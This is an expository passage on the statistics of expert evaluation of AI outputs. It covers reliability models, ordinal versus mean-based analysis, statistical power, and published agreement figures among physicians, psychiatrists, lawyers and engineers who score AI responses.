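Generalizability theory extends the intraclass correlation to designs with several sources of error. *Exploring LLM Autoscoring Reliability in Large-Scale Writing Assessments Using Generalizability Theory* (2025) separates seven sources of variation: the person, the task, the rater, the three pairings of these, and the combination of all three, which includes the residual. If people do well on some tasks and badly on others, adding tasks will improve reliability more than adding raters. In an evaluation of AI, the systems correspond to the people, and the items they work on,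 such as X-ray images, correspond to the tasks. For an automated judge, prompt wording, model choice and repeated runs can each be a source of variation, as in *How many prompts, models, and runs?* (2026), a tutorial on language-model ratings of how appropriately second-language learners use the language. Researchers have also decomposed the variance in physicians' grades on HealthBench, a test of medical answers.

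### More raters or more artefacts

The Spearman-Brown formula predicts the reliability of an average from the reliability R of a single rater:

reliability of k raters = kR / (1 + (k − 1)R)

If one rater has a reliability of 0.45, three together have (3 × 0.45) / (1 + 2 × 0.45) = 1.35 / 1.90 = 0.71, and five have 2.25 / 2.80 = 0.80. The first two extra raters add 0.26, but the next two add only 0.09, and it takes 11 raters to reach 0.90.

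The formula assumes that the raters are equally reliable and make independent errors. If they all trained at a hospital that taught them to overlook the same kind of fracture, averaging their scores will not remove that mistake, and the formula will count it as quality. Running one automated judge five times has the same weakness. Averaging the runs reduces occasion error, but not the judge's severity or its tendency to score particular reports too high or too low.

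More raters per artefact are worth paying for when each artefact's score matters, for example when a hospital decides whether to send out a particular report. They also help when evaluators check an automated metric artefact by artefact, because noise in the expert scores limits how strongly any metric can correlate with them.

Comparing the average scores of two AI systems is different. For n reports with k raters each, ignoring severity, the variance of a system's average is

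artefact variance / n + residual variance / (n × k)

Scoring more reports shrinks both the artefact and residual terms, but adding raters per report shrinks only the residual term. For the two radiologists, artefact variance was 0.63 and residual variance 0.26. Suppose two systems differ by 0.2 of a level, and a hospital wants an 80% chance of detecting this at 5% significance. It needs about 350 reports from each system with one radiologist per report and about 300 with two, so using two raises the number of readings per system from 350 to 600. Even with a perfectly reliable panel it would need about 250 reports, because most of the uncertainty comes from which reports were sampled.

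Averages over many artefacts can be reliable even when individual scores are unreliable. In *How to Evaluate a Summarizer* (2021), ordinal alpha was only 0.22 for the coherence of summaries and 0.27 for repetition, yet the split-half reliabilities, which compare results from two halves of the ratings, were 0.96 and 0.95.

The rule of adding reports rather than raters has two exceptions. The first is when both systems describe the same images. The difficulty of each image then largely cancels out of the comparison, so rater noise makes up more of the remaining uncertainty and extra raters help more. The second is when raters differ in how much they favour one system's style over the other's. If that preference has a standard deviation of 0.3 levels across radiologists, a panel of three leaves a standard error of at least 0.17 levels in the comparison, however many reports they read. This is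 nearly as large as the difference the hospital wants to detect. Twelve radiologists who each read a quarter as many reports would halve that minimum with the same total number of readings.

### The many-facet Rasch model

On large projects, different experts usually score different artefacts. If the strictest radiologist happens to read most of one system's reports, that system's average will be too low. The many-facet Rasch model corrects for this. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026) traces it to work by Linacre from 1989 and gives the equation for tests of people. With artefacts in place of people, it is

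log(P(k) / P(k−1)) = θ − δ − λ − τ(k)

P(k) is the probability that a rater gives an artefact level k on some dimension of quality. θ is the quality of the artefact, δ is how hard it is to score well on that dimension, λ is the rater's severity, and τ(k) is the threshold between level k − 1 and level k. θ, δ, λ and τ(k) are all in logits, the units of log odds, so one can subtract a rater's severity from an artefact's quality.

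On a single dimension with δ = 0 and thresholds of −1.5, 0 and 1.5, a radiologist with severity 0 scoring a report of quality 0.5 has log odds of 0.5 + 1.5 = 2 for a 2 over a 1, 0.5 for a 3 over a 2, and −1 for a 4 over a 3. The probabilities of the four levels are therefore 4%, 29%, 49% and 18%. For a radiologist with severity 1, they are 18%, 49%, 29% and 4%. The first radiologist gives this report 2.8 on average and the second 2.2, and in the model, the whole gap comes from the difference in severity. Analysts fit the model to all the scores at once, which gives them an estimate of each artefact's quality adjusted for who scored it. They also get estimates of each rater's severity and of the size of each step on the scale, so they don't have to assume the steps are equal.

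Correcting for raters' strictness works only if their workloads overlap. If radiologist A reads only system X's reports and radiologist B reads only system Y's, low scores for X could mean that X is worse or that A is stricter, and no model can separate the two. Either both radiologists need to read some of the same reports, or each needs to read some from both systems.

The basic model also gives each rater one severity for all artefacts and all time. In practice severity drifts, so *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* advises monitoring it. It can depend on the material too. *Using Large Language Models to Assess Teachers' Pedagogical Content Knowledge* (2025) compared three kinds of scorer for teachers' written answers: people, a machine-learning model and a large language model. On one of its two tasks, the strictness of the human scorers changed more from scenario to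 scenario than that of either machine. (Readers need to check the sign in such papers. In this one, a higher severity value means a more lenient rater.)

Analysts can add a term for the rater's reaction to certain material, or treat poor fit as a sign that something is wrong with the scoring. Those in the Rasch tradition prefer the second. *Rating the Raters* (2026), which applies the Rasch model to language models rating hateful comments, describes this as requiring the data to fit the model, not the reverse. It also uses the order of the thresholds to check the scale. If the threshold for a 3 lies above the threshold for a 4, a 3 is not the most likely score at any level of quality, which may mean that raters can't tell a 3 from a 2 or a 4.

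*Evaluating LLM-as-a-Judge Beyond Score Alignment* (2026) fits the model to scores for summaries on a five-level scale, separately for human and language-model raters, so that each group can have its own thresholds. However, each fit also sets its own zero point, so the severity estimates compare raters within a group and don't by themselves show whether the language models are stricter than people. A joint fit would show this, but it would require assuming that both groups use the levels in the same way.

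Besides severity, analysts look for halo, the tendency to let an impression of one dimension influence the scores for others. *LLM Judges as Raters* tested for this. A first comparison suggested that the automated judges showed at least as much halo as trained people. When both were compared on the same scoring scheme, the automated judges showed no credible excess of halo, and the paper left the question open.

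### The dispute over averages

Generalizability theory and most published comparisons average the level numbers, although Stevens's rules forbid this for ordinal scales. *The use of rating and Likert scales in Natural Language Generation* (Amidei, Piwek and Willis, 2019) reviewed 135 papers on systems that write text. Of the 85 that used rating or Likert scales, 68 treated the scores as interval data, and only 3 of those justified it. The reviewers inferred this treatment from the statistics each paper reported, so the count doesn't measure what researchers believed about their scales.

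Critics of treating ordinal scores as numbers object that the levels are not quantities, so renumbering them can change the result. In an example from Williams, renumbering changes the p-value of a t-test from 0.106 to below 0.001, while a rank-based test gives 0.33 with either numbering.

Liddell and Kruschke (2018), in *Analyzing ordinal data with metric models*, looked at articles mentioning Likert scales in three psychology journals and found that every one that analysed ordinal data treated it as metric. They showed that this can produce false alarms, missed effects and even reversed effects, in which the group with the lower true average appears to have the higher one. Averaging several ordinal items did not help.

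Rounding alone can reverse a comparison, even if the scale's levels are evenly spaced. Ethayarajh and Jurafsky (2022), in *The Authenticity Gap in Human Evaluation*, prove this for raters who round a continuous impression up to the next level. Suppose every text from system A is worth 2.9, which rounds up to 3. Half of system B's texts are worth 2.1 and half 3.1, which round up to 3 and 4. System A is better on average (2.9 against 2.6) but scores lower (3.0 against 3.5). Such reversals can occur only when the systems' average quality differs by less than one level, as is usual when comparing a new version with the last one.

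Defenders of averages reply that a statistical test needs assumptions about how numbers are distributed, not about what they stand for. The classic statement of this view is a 1953 parable by the psychometrician Frederic Lord, which *A reanalysis of Lord's statistical treatment of football numbers* (2009) presents as a challenge to Stevens. In the parable, a professor sells shirt numbers to football players from a machine, and one team complains that its numbers are too low. A statistician averages the numbers to test the complaint. The professor protests that shirt numbers aren't even ordinal. The statistician answers that "the numbers don't remember where they came from", a line quoted in *On the Statistical Mistreatment of Index Numbers*.

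The statistician is right about the complaint, because it concerns the numbers themselves, but his test could not show that the team plays badly. Similarly, a t-test can show that one system's average score is higher than another's, but not that its reports are better.

Amidei and colleagues criticise unexplained averaging, but they accept the methodologist Geoff Norman's conclusion that parametric tests are quite robust with ordinal data. *The reliability of parametric methods in the case of rating scales* (2023) found in simulations that these tests had advantages over rank-based ones and lost only a modest amount of power compared with the same tests on continuous measurements. It recommends samples about 25% larger to make up for the loss.

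### Ordered probit and logit models

The critics' usual alternative is a threshold model. It assumes that each report has a quality on a continuous scale that nobody sees, and that thresholds cut this scale into levels. A report below the first threshold gets a 1, one between the first and second gets a 2, and so on. In the ordered probit version, quality follows a normal distribution:

P(score is k or lower) = Φ((τ(k) − μ) / σ)

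Here μ is a system's average quality, σ is the spread of that quality, and Φ(z) is the share of a standard normal distribution that lies below z. To account for raters, analysts subtract a term for the rater's severity from μ.

Consider two systems that each write 100 reports:

| | 1 (unusable) | 2 (major work) | 3 (minor work) | 4 (usable) | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **System X** | 4 | 26 | 46 | 24 | 2.90 |
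| **System Y** | 16 | 19 | 24 | 41 | 2.90 |

The means are identical, but Y has four times as many unusable reports. If both systems produced unusable reports at the same rate, a gap this large would occur less than once in 100 such comparisons.

The hidden scale has no natural units, so analysts can set X's average to 0 and its spread to 1. X's percentages then put the thresholds at −1.75, −0.52 and 0.71. For instance, Φ(−1.75) is 4%, X's share of ones. With the same thresholds, an average of 0.25 and a spread of 2 reproduce Y's row. Y is therefore slightly better on average and much less consistent.

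Varying Y's average quality while keeping everything else the same produces all three of Liddell and Kruschke's errors. At 0.25, Y is better than X but their mean scores are equal, so comparing means misses the difference. At 0.1, Y is still better but its mean score is 2.82, below X's 2.90, which reverses the order. At 0, the systems are equally good on average but Y's mean score is 2.77, which could cause a false alarm in a large sample. These errors occur because the scale stops at 4, so Y's excellent reports score no higher than its good ones while its bad reports still lower the mean. Uneven steps are not the cause, since the thresholds in this example are equally spaced.

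The standard ordinal model does not detect this. It gives both systems the same spread and estimates only a shift, so it would find X and Y nearly tied. Rank tests have the same problem, because a random report from Y scores higher than a random one from X 39% of the time and lower 34% of the time. Schnuerch, Haaf and colleagues (2022), in *Meaningful Comparisons With Ordinal-Scale Items*, argue that this problem matters more than the choice between means and ranks. They recommend first checking whether one distribution is better at every cut-off. Here neither is, because Y has more reports at level 2 or below (35 against 30) but fewer at level 3 or below (59 against 76), a trade-off hidden by any single number that ranks the two systems.

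The ordered logit model replaces the normal curve with a logistic one, which makes effects easier to interpret. A shift of 0.7 roughly doubles the odds of scoring above any given threshold. Statisticians call this the proportional odds model because the odds change by the same factor at every threshold. *A brief introduction on latent variable based ordinal regression models* (2023) describes two ways to relax this assumption: letting an effect differ between thresholds, and letting the spread differ between groups, as is needed for X and Y. Software for fitting these models is now readily available. Bürkner and Vuorre (2019) provide a tutorial for psychologists, and Syiem and Velloso (2026) work through examples for human-computer interaction researchers in *Better Assumptions, Stronger Conclusions*.

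Threshold models also have a weakness, because the averages they estimate on the hidden scale depend on the assumed shape of the distribution. Those averages define the "true" order in Liddell and Kruschke's reversals. The assumption is hard to test with only four levels. The two rows above, for example, supply six independent percentages to fit the model's five adjustable numbers.

People can often make a practical decision without using the hidden scale. If reports at the four levels take 30, 20, 5 and 0 minutes to correct, X's reports take an average of 8.7 minutes each and Y's take 9.8. Minutes can be averaged legitimately because they are quantities. If the hospital sends reports out unread, only the unusable ones may matter, and Y is far worse by that measure.

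Means are a reasonable summary when few scores lie at the ends of the scale and the systems have similar spreads. They are risky for good AI systems, whose scores cluster at the top. *Are Caption Metrics Broken?* (2026), in which deaf, hard-of-hearing and hearing people rated captions from 1 to 7, includes examples of both cases. Its quality ratings had little skew, but in some conditions 37% of the ratings for understanding were at the maximum. The researchers ran their main analyses with both linear and ordinal models, a check that takes only a few extra lines of code.

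Neither kind of average represents users for whom one terrible output ruins a system. Ethayarajh and Jurafsky point out that even occasional offensive output may make a chatbot unusable, whatever its average score. They propose asking people to read a sample of output from each of two systems and estimate how likely they are to prefer one over the other. They tested this on stories written by people and by four sizes of GPT-3, an early language model. Beforehand, they listed five preferences they expected to find, such as larger models over smaller ones. Their method recovered all five, while averages on a five-point scale recovered two. This supports their method only if those expectations were right, and the raters were not experts.

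### Statistical power

Power is the probability that a study will detect a difference that exists. Researchers usually aim for at least 80%, but evaluations of AI writing often fall well short.

*With Little Power Comes Great Responsibility* (Card, Henderson and colleagues, 2020) examined 117 comparisons from 41 papers at a 2019 conference on language processing. In 69% of the experiments, people rated at most 100 items, and the most common design had three raters per item. The paper then estimated from several large datasets how much items and raters vary, and used the estimates to simulate new studies. With the variation typical of most of these datasets, three raters per item and 100 items were too few to reliably detect a difference between systems smaller than 0.2 on a scale from 0 to 1, or 0.6 of a level on a four-level scale. Even with low variation, detecting a difference of 0.05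 with 100 items took ten or more ratings per item.

Howcroft and Rieser (2021), in *What happens if you treat ordinal ratings as interval data?*, argued that the usual analysis makes this worse. They fitted ordered probit models to six datasets, used the results to simulate ratings of two systems, and analysed those ratings with both linear and ordinal models. The ordinal model detected the difference more often in every setting, and with 50 items it was about as powerful as the linear model with 100. Its advantage was greatest when ratings were noisy and differences small. Nine of the 12 real differences they estimated were below 0.46 on the hidden scale. Unless variation is low, a study with 100 items and three ratings each would need the ordinal model to reach 80% power for a difference of that size.

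Howcroft and Rieser's simulations support using an ordinal model, but halving the number of expert readings is probably optimistic for real scores, so the figure is a poor basis for planning a study. They generated their data from an ordered probit model, so the ordinal analysis matched the data exactly, which never happens with real raters. They ran 100 simulated studies per setting, which leaves an error of up to 5 percentage points in each estimate of power. All the settings they describe contained a real difference, so the comparison doesn't show whether the ordinal model also produces more false positives. Most of the ratings behind the simulations came from crowd workers, whose noise may differ from that of experts.

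Larger samples are the more dependable remedy, but they are expensive. In *Revisiting the Gold Standard*, Liu, Fabbri and colleagues (2022) had crowd workers check which facts from a reference summary appeared in machine-written ones. For pairs of systems that differed by one to two points on a version of ROUGE, the word-overlap metric, statistical power was about 0.20 with 100 summaries and only about 0.50 with 500. With 100 summaries, power reached 0.80 only when the gap was above five points. These workers made yes-or-no decisions and agreed unusually well (alpha was about 0.75), so expert scores on a vaguer scale could easily need more artefacts.

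Low power also distorts the differences that studies find, as Card and colleagues emphasise. With 100 reports for each of the two systems that differ by 0.2 of a level, and one radiologist per report, a study has about a one-in-three chance of a significant result. The observed difference must be at least 0.26 to be significant, so every significant result in the right direction overstates the true difference by 30% or more. If only the significant studies get published, readers will see a consistent but exaggerated advantage.

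Card and colleagues recommend simulating a study before collecting any scores. The evaluator assumes a difference worth detecting, estimates the variation between artefacts and raters from a pilot or earlier data, generates thousands of artificial datasets, and counts how many give a significant result with the planned test. For X and Y, the difference worth detecting would be in the share of unusable reports, because comparing their means would show no difference however many reports were included.

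## How far experts agree when they score the same output

An evaluator who simulates a study before running it has to assume how much the raters will differ. Published values of chance-corrected agreement between experts range from below zero to nearly 1, and some of that variation is unrelated to how carefully the experts read.

### Physicians

HealthBench, OpenAI's test of medical answers, contains an unusually large number of repeated expert judgements. Physicians read an AI system's reply to a health question and decided whether it met a written criterion, such as one about emergency referrals or asking for missing information. Borgohain and Mariathas (2026), in *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench*, analysed 60,896 of these judgements by 186 physicians. The judgements cover 29,511 cases, each consisting of one reply judged on one of 34 criteria, and 94% of the cases had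 exactly two physicians. The physicians disagreed on 22.5% of the cases.

Agreement on the other 77.5% sounds comfortable, but the physicians marked criteria as met 77% of the time. Two people who did that without reading the replies would disagree on 2 × 0.77 × 0.23 = 35.4% of cases. The average disagreement between two physicians was 22.0%. (The share of split cases is slightly higher because one dissenter is enough to split a larger panel.) The formula for Krippendorff's alpha then gives a chance-corrected agreement of

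1 − 0.220 / 0.354 = 0.38

Borgohain and Mariathas fitted a model of the kind used in generalizability theory to find out where the disagreement comes from. They attributed 2.4% of the variance in the judgements to the physician, 15.8% to the criterion, and 81.8% to a residual, which they treat as physicians' reactions to particular cases plus occasion error. However, their model has no term for the case itself. If two physicians both accept one reply and both reject another, they agree completely, but the model counts the difference between the replies as residual variance.

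The published figures allow a rough correction. An agreement of 0.38 means that two physicians' judgements of the same case share about 38% of their variance. About 16 of those percentage points come from the criterion, because some criteria are easier to meet than others. The other 22 must come from differences between replies that both physicians noticed. Those 22 points are agreement, yet they make up more than a quarter of the published residual. Disagreement that isn't explained by some physicians being more lenient overall is still the largest part of the variance, at about 60%.

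Agreement is lower within a single criterion, at about 0.22 / (1 − 0.16) = 0.26, because differences in difficulty between criteria no longer raise it. An evaluator who wants to know which replies handle emergency referrals well should expect agreement closer to 0.26 than to 0.38.

Borgohain and Mariathas also compare their 2.4% with an intraclass correlation of 0.43 between clinicians in MedHELM, another medical benchmark, and suggest that HealthBench's yes-or-no format may explain the gap. But the two numbers aren't comparable, because the 2.4% is the effect of some physicians being more lenient than others and should be low, whereas the 0.43 is the share of variance that comes from the artefacts and should be high. The comparable HealthBench figure is 0.38, which is close to MedHELM's.

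Because leniency has only a small effect, correcting for strict and lenient physicians would barely help. Removing the votes of seven outliers lowered the rate of split cases by only 0.06 percentage points. Borgohain and Mariathas also could not reliably predict which cases would split. A model using features such as the length of the reply and the wording of the criterion scored 0.58 on a measure where guessing scores 0.5.

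Missing information had the clearest effect on how often physicians disagreed. Physicians had separately tagged some of the health questions by type of uncertainty. When a question was ambiguous or left out facts a doctor would need, physicians disagreed on 28.0% of the cases. When the question was complete but the medicine itself was uncertain, they disagreed on 13.4%, about the same as the 13.2% for questions with no uncertainty. Physicians apparently disagree more about how an AI system should respond to a patient who hasn't said enough than about how it should handle a question that medicine hasn't settled.

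This finding is weaker because the comparison did not hold the criteria constant. Questions with missing facts are probably scored on different criteria, such as whether the reply asks for more detail, and criteria about seeking context had the highest rate of split cases (30.0%). The tags also explain only 3.4% of the variation in whether physicians split. Adding the missing facts is an easy way to improve a test, but most of the disagreement would probably remain.

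Physicians agree more when they have a reference answer to check against. In *Evaluating Large Language Model Raters for German Open-Response Clinical Questions*, Philipp, Fassbender and colleagues (2026) had ten physicians judge five language models' answers to 200 exam-style questions. The physicians saw a reference answer and marked each AI answer as correct or incorrect, or abstained. They had no discussion or calibration beforehand. Across the 45 pairs of physicians, agreement averaged 84% and kappa averaged 0.61.

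That kappa probably overstates agreement somewhat, because it excludes every answer on which either physician abstained. Physicians abstained most often when answers were hardest to judge. Over the full set of 3,800 questions, the median physician abstained on 13.7% of answers to the hardest questions and 2.7% of answers to the easiest.

The same ten physicians agreed far less when they rated each question's difficulty as easy, medium or hard (alpha = 0.21). They had no reference answer for difficulty, and a question that is routine in one specialty can be hard in another.

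Exact matches are even less common on scales with more levels. *Clinicians Created a Tool to Grade Medical AI* (Yesil, 2026) describes OMNI, a scoring tool for medical AI. In a trial of the tool, 15 clinicians scored 250 items, most of them AI-generated, on ten four-level scales. On average, two clinicians chose the same level between 31% and 53% of the time. If they had scored at random, with each level equally likely, they would have matched 25% of the time. Merging neighbouring levels raised agreement to between 59% and 80%, so many mismatches were small.

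### Agreement by dimension

Experts who agree on one aspect of a piece of work may disagree completely on another. Xie, Anderson and colleagues (2026), in *CLARA*, asked education researchers to score how well groups of people had worked together. The material was transcripts of ten human discussions, not AI output, but the same experts scored each transcript on seven dimensions from 0 to 100, with two or three experts per transcript. Their alphas run from 0.73 down to below zero:

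| Dimension | Alpha | Average gap between two experts | Standard deviation of scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conflict | 0.73 | 10.9 | 19.4 |
| Contribution | 0.57 | 7.2 | 9.8 |
| Communication | 0.53 | 6.8 | 7.6 |
| Constructive | 0.47 | 6.4 | 8.8 |
| Climate | 0.30 | 7.9 | 8.1 |
| Context | 0.11 | 20.0 | 17.2 |
| Compatibility | −0.09 | 12.6 | 11.4 |

The experts' scores were closer together on climate, the emotional tone of a discussion (7.9 points apart), than on conflict (10.9), so the lower alpha for climate doesn't mean it is harder to judge. Alpha is lower because the ten discussions had similar climates, which made even small gaps between experts large compared with the differences between discussions. The experts did disagree substantially on context, where their scores were 20 points apart on average. All seven alphas are also very uncertain because they are based on only ten discussions.

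Xie and colleagues report an overall alpha of 0.64, higher than the alpha for six of the seven dimensions. It is higher because it pools dimensions with different averages. Conflict scores averaged 47 and compatibility scores 77, so the experts' agreement that conflict scores are generally lower raises the overall alpha, though that agreement doesn't help anyone tell a good discussion from a bad one. Pooling the criteria in HealthBench has the same effect, raising agreement from about 0.26 to 0.38.

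In a second part of the study, four people with backgrounds in education used a 1-to-5 scale to score 42 AI-written answers to questions about the discussions. The intraclass correlation for a single rater was 0.67 for whether the answer cited specific evidence, 0.59 for accuracy and 0.44 for helpfulness. A rater can point to a missing citation, but helpfulness depends on who is asking and why. The average of the four raters' scores was much more reliable, at 0.76 or higher on every dimension.

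Some of the lowest agreement is in mental health. In *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback in Mental Health*, Jafari, Rust and colleagues (2026) had three psychiatrists score 360 AI responses to messages from fictional users in distress. The psychiatrists attended a 90-minute calibration session and then used eight five-level scales with a written description of each level. The intraclass correlation for one psychiatrist ranged from 0.09 for boundaries (how clearly the response states the limits of what an AI can do) to 0.30 for active listening. Averaging all three psychiatrists' scores raised these values to only 0.22 and 0.56. *A clinically validated framework for auditing AI chatbot behavior in mental health* (2026) reports a similar single-rater value, 0.31, for 27 clinicians who looked for concerning behaviour in chatbot replies.

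The subject alone doesn't explain such low values. In *What Users Cannot See* (2026), two experts rated emotional support from AI systems, with a quadratic kappa of 0.80 for how far a response soothes the user and 0.69 for how far it reframes the problem. Kappa was 0.40 for how far it endorses the user's view, with an interval from 0.04 to 0.64. These experts may have agreed more because their task was closer to describing what a response does than to grading how good it is.

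### Law and engineering

Studies of legal work report nearly the whole range of agreement. In *AIReg-Bench* (Marino, Hunter and colleagues, 2025), six annotators with legal training, from students to qualified lawyers, read 120 AI-written excerpts of technical documentation. They scored how likely each described system was to comply with an article of the EU AI Act, from 1 (very low probability) to 5 (very high). Three annotators scored each excerpt, and alpha was 0.65. Two annotators had strong, opposite biases, one scoring 0.92 of a level too low and the other 0.60 too high. Excluding them would have raised alpha to 0.79, but Marino and colleagues kept them to avoid choosing raters after seeing the scores. A model that adjusted for each annotator's severity might have achieved much of the same improvement without dropping anyone.

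The wide variation in the excerpts' quality also raised the agreement coefficient, as coefficients of this kind rise when the items are easy to tell apart. Marino and colleagues had instructed the language model to make about a third of the systems compliant and the rest non-compliant. Even so, one excerpt about credit scoring received a 1 and two 5s.

Two lawyers in *Evaluating Legal Reasoning Traces with Legal Issue Tree Rubrics* (2025) reached an alpha of 0.87 using a more detailed rubric, which broke each case into a tree of separate legal issues. Alpha was only 0.10 in *JUDGEBERT* (2025), where annotators judged whether a simplified legal text had kept its legal meaning. This contrast fits the pattern in the medical results, where agreement is high when experts check work against a list and low when each has to decide alone what matters. But the studies differ in too many other ways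 to establish the cause.

Some very high agreement figures from law mean little because the experts rated nearly all the output favourably. In *LP-Eval* (2026), experts rated 200 legal propositions written by two language models and marked only 5 as invalid. AC1 was 0.96, but two raters who each rejected 2.5% of the propositions at random, without reading any, would reach 0.95. In *From Judgments to Issues* (2026), nearly all of the scores were close to 5 out of 5. AC2 never fell below 0.93, although on one dimension the two annotators gave the same score only 64% of the time.

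In data from *On the Effectiveness of LLM-as-a-judge for Code Generation and Summarization* (2025), three annotators from a pool of nine scored each of 1,163 code summaries from 1 to 5. In *When Agreement Hides Disagreement* (2026), He, Shan and colleagues recalculated agreement on these scores using ordinal distances and got an alpha of 0.75 for whether the summary covers what the code does, 0.52 for conciseness and 0.50 for fluency. A programmer can check against the code whether a summary is complete, while conciseness is more a matter of taste.

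He and colleagues also found that all three annotators gave the same score to between 30% and 64% of the summaries, depending on the dimension and the programming language, and three different scores to between 3% and 12%. Agreement was much lower for human-written commit messages, the short notes in which programmers explain a change. Six raters gave identical scores for how well the message described the change on only 8.5% of the messages, and on nearly half the highest and lowest scores were at least two levels apart. An evaluator could use the average score with some confidence for most of the summaries, but it would hide substantial disagreement on nearly half of the commit messages.

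For *SAFARI*, Wu, Wang and colleagues (2026) had two functional-safety engineers independently review each of 3,000 analyses of what could go wrong if a car accelerated unintentionally. The engineers agreed about 90% of the time, and a senior colleague settled the rest. This figure is hard to compare with the other figures because Wu and colleagues don't correct it for chance, even though some risk ratings were much more common than others. The engineers were also reviewing other engineers' analyses, and two people who mostly accept existing work will agree with each other.

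The main studies compare as follows. The coefficients differ, so only large gaps between rows mean anything.

| Study | Raters | What they scored | Scale | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Borgohain and Mariathas | 186 physicians, usually two per case | AI replies to health questions | Met or unmet | 0.38 |
| Philipp and colleagues | Ten physicians | 1,000 AI answers to exam questions | Correct or incorrect | Kappa 0.61 |
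| Jafari and colleagues | Three psychiatrists | 360 AI responses to users in distress | 1 to 5 | ICC 0.09 to 0.30 |
| Xie and colleagues | Four people in education | 42 AI answers about discussions | 1 to 5 | ICC 0.44 to 0.67 |
| Marino and colleagues | Six legal annotators, three per excerpt | 120 AI-written compliance documents | 1 to 5 | Alpha 0.65 |
| He and colleagues | Nine annotators, three per summary | 1,163 code summaries | 1 to 5 | Alpha 0.50 to 0.75 |

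### Error or legitimate difference

Many researchers regard disagreement between experts as error that evaluators should reduce. The best-known statement of this view is *Noise: A Flaw in Human Judgment* (2021) by Daniel Kahneman, Olivier Sibony and Cass Sunstein. Borgohain and Mariathas take their categories from this book. The remedies are clearer rubrics, training and averaging. Yang, Ko and Woo (2026), in *The Reliability of Human Evaluation of Large Language Models in Health Care*, recommend breaking broad concepts into specific items, giving an example response for each score, and holding practice rounds before scoring.

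Others argue that much of the disagreement is informative. In *Truth Is a Lie* (2015), Lora Aroyo and Chris Welty rejected the assumption that every item has one true label, and traced disagreement to ambiguous material, vague guidelines and differences between annotators. Amidei, Piwek and Willis made a related point about computer-generated questions in *Rethinking the Agreement in Human Evaluation Tasks* (2018). People use language differently, so a developer who accepts only evaluations with high agreement may reward text that is less like human language. In *We Need to Consider Disagreement in Evaluation* (2021), Basile and colleagues want evaluators to model disagreement instead of forcing a consensus.

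Jafari and colleagues provide some of the best evidence for the second view, because they interviewed their psychiatrists after the scoring. On boundaries, expert C gave a 2 to 332 of the 360 responses, including 96% of those that expert A gave a 4. C explained that a response deserved a high score only if it told the user outright that it came from an AI and not a professional. A required only that the response not claim to be therapy and that it suggest professional help. Neither expert was careless, but they applied different standards, and averaging a 4 and a 2 gives a 3, which matches neither standard.

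Jafari and colleagues conclude that better measurement cannot resolve such differences, but their evidence doesn't establish this. A rubric could separate the question of whether a response says it comes from an AI from the question of whether it should. A and C could hardly dispute the first, and the second is a policy decision that the organisation running the chatbot has to make anyway. Nobody tested whether the psychiatrists would agree under such a rubric.

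Alpha for boundaries was −0.20, which Jafari and colleagues take to mean that when one psychiatrist scored high, the others scored low. But alpha can also be negative because some psychiatrists score much more harshly than others. Alpha pools everyone's scores, so if C nearly always gives a 2 and A always gives a 3, 4 or 5, two scores for the same response will differ more than two scores drawn at random from the pool, even if neither ranks the responses in the opposite order to the other.

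The study's methods section defines 5 as the best score on every scale, but the analysis treats C's high scores on the two scales for potential harm, 4.73 and 4.78, as a sign that C saw more harm than the other raters did. If 5 was the best score on those scales too, C thought the responses were almost harmless and was not a consistently demanding rater.

Having experts score the same work twice would help to tell error from legitimate difference. Someone with a different standard will repeat the same unusual score, while someone who was tired or guessing often won't. Neither HealthBench nor the psychiatrists' study had experts do this. Outside AI, Borgohain and Mariathas cite a study of pathologists who read the same breast biopsies on two occasions. For atypia, a borderline finding, the pathologists repeated their own diagnosis only 53% of the time. If physicians are similarly inconsistent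 when they judge AI replies, a good part of their disagreement is error.

Unless a study tests whether disagreement is legitimate, calling it legitimate can excuse any result. *JUDGEBERT* describes its alpha of 0.10 as unproblematic because legal meaning is open to interpretation. That may be true, but such a low alpha could also mean that the annotators misunderstood the task.

The right remedy for disagreement between experts depends on its cause. More readings help if the experts were careless, and more complete questions help if they lacked context. If they hold different standards, averaging more experts' scores only gives a more precise estimate of a compromise, so the evaluator should either choose a standard openly or report the results for each one. Evaluators need to keep the individual scores, not only the averages, to do any of this.

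### Repeating whole evaluations

Even when the experts on one panel agree, another panel might reach a different conclusion, because the evaluator's choice of outputs, instructions and raters could have shaped the result. The only way to find out is to repeat the whole evaluation with a new panel.

ReproHum, a project involving many laboratories, set out to repeat human evaluations of language technology. Anya Belz and colleagues describe the search for suitable studies in *Missing Information, Unresponsive Authors, Experimental Flaws* (2023). Only 13% of the papers they considered were both practical to repeat and documented well enough, even after they had asked the authors for missing details. Before the first repetition, they found flaws in all but one of the experiments they had selected, serious enough to make them question whether repeating them would be meaningful.

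The project changed its design as a result. The researchers corrected and standardised each experiment instead of copying it, and then had two laboratories run the new version. If the two results differ, flaws in the original can't explain the difference. The drawback is that this measures how repeatable a well-run evaluation is, not whether the published findings were right. Many of the original experiments also used crowd workers, so the results apply only partly to expert panels.

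In *Evaluating Multimodal LLMs for Inpatient Diagnosis* (2026), a second panel of clinicians rescored 30 cases that an earlier panel had scored. On every dimension, a group of language models matched the first panel's scores more closely than the second panel did. The comparison is uneven because the models' scores covered 300 case diagnoses, ten times as many. Still, the fact that a similar panel couldn't reproduce the first panel's scores better is a reason to worry about treating those scores as the truth.

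### How often studies report reliability

Readers often can't judge the reliability of expert scores because papers don't report it. Mei and colleagues found that only about half of the computational linguistics papers with several raters gave any measure of agreement. Such reporting seems even rarer in health care. *A framework for human evaluation of large language models in healthcare* (Tam, Sivarajkumar and colleagues, 2024) reviewed 142 studies in which people evaluated language models. Cohen's kappa appeared in 5 of the studies and the intraclass correlation in 3, compared with 17 for the t-test. Some of the others may have reported simple percentage agreement or rarer coefficients, which the review doesn't count separately.

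Tam and colleagues mistakenly list the t-test among the methods for measuring agreement between evaluators. A t-test compares averages. If one physician gives ten replies a 1 and ten a 5, and another does the reverse, their averages are identical and the t-test shows no difference, even though they score every reply at opposite ends of the scale.

Most studies also did not report blinding. Only 41 of the 142 stated that evaluators didn't know whether a text came from an AI system or a person, 20 stated that evaluators did know, and 80 gave no information. Knowing the source can inflate agreement as well as bias the scores, because two physicians who both distrust AI may mark the same texts down and look reliable.

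The smallest studies were of the riskiest uses. For clinical decision support, in which a language model helps doctors to diagnose or treat, the median study had 2 evaluators and 22 samples. If the two radiologists' kappa of 0.48 had come from only 22 reports, its 95% interval would run from about 0.2 to 0.8, a range that covers poor to excellent agreement. Tam and colleagues suggest that qualified evaluators for this work are harder to find and more expensive.

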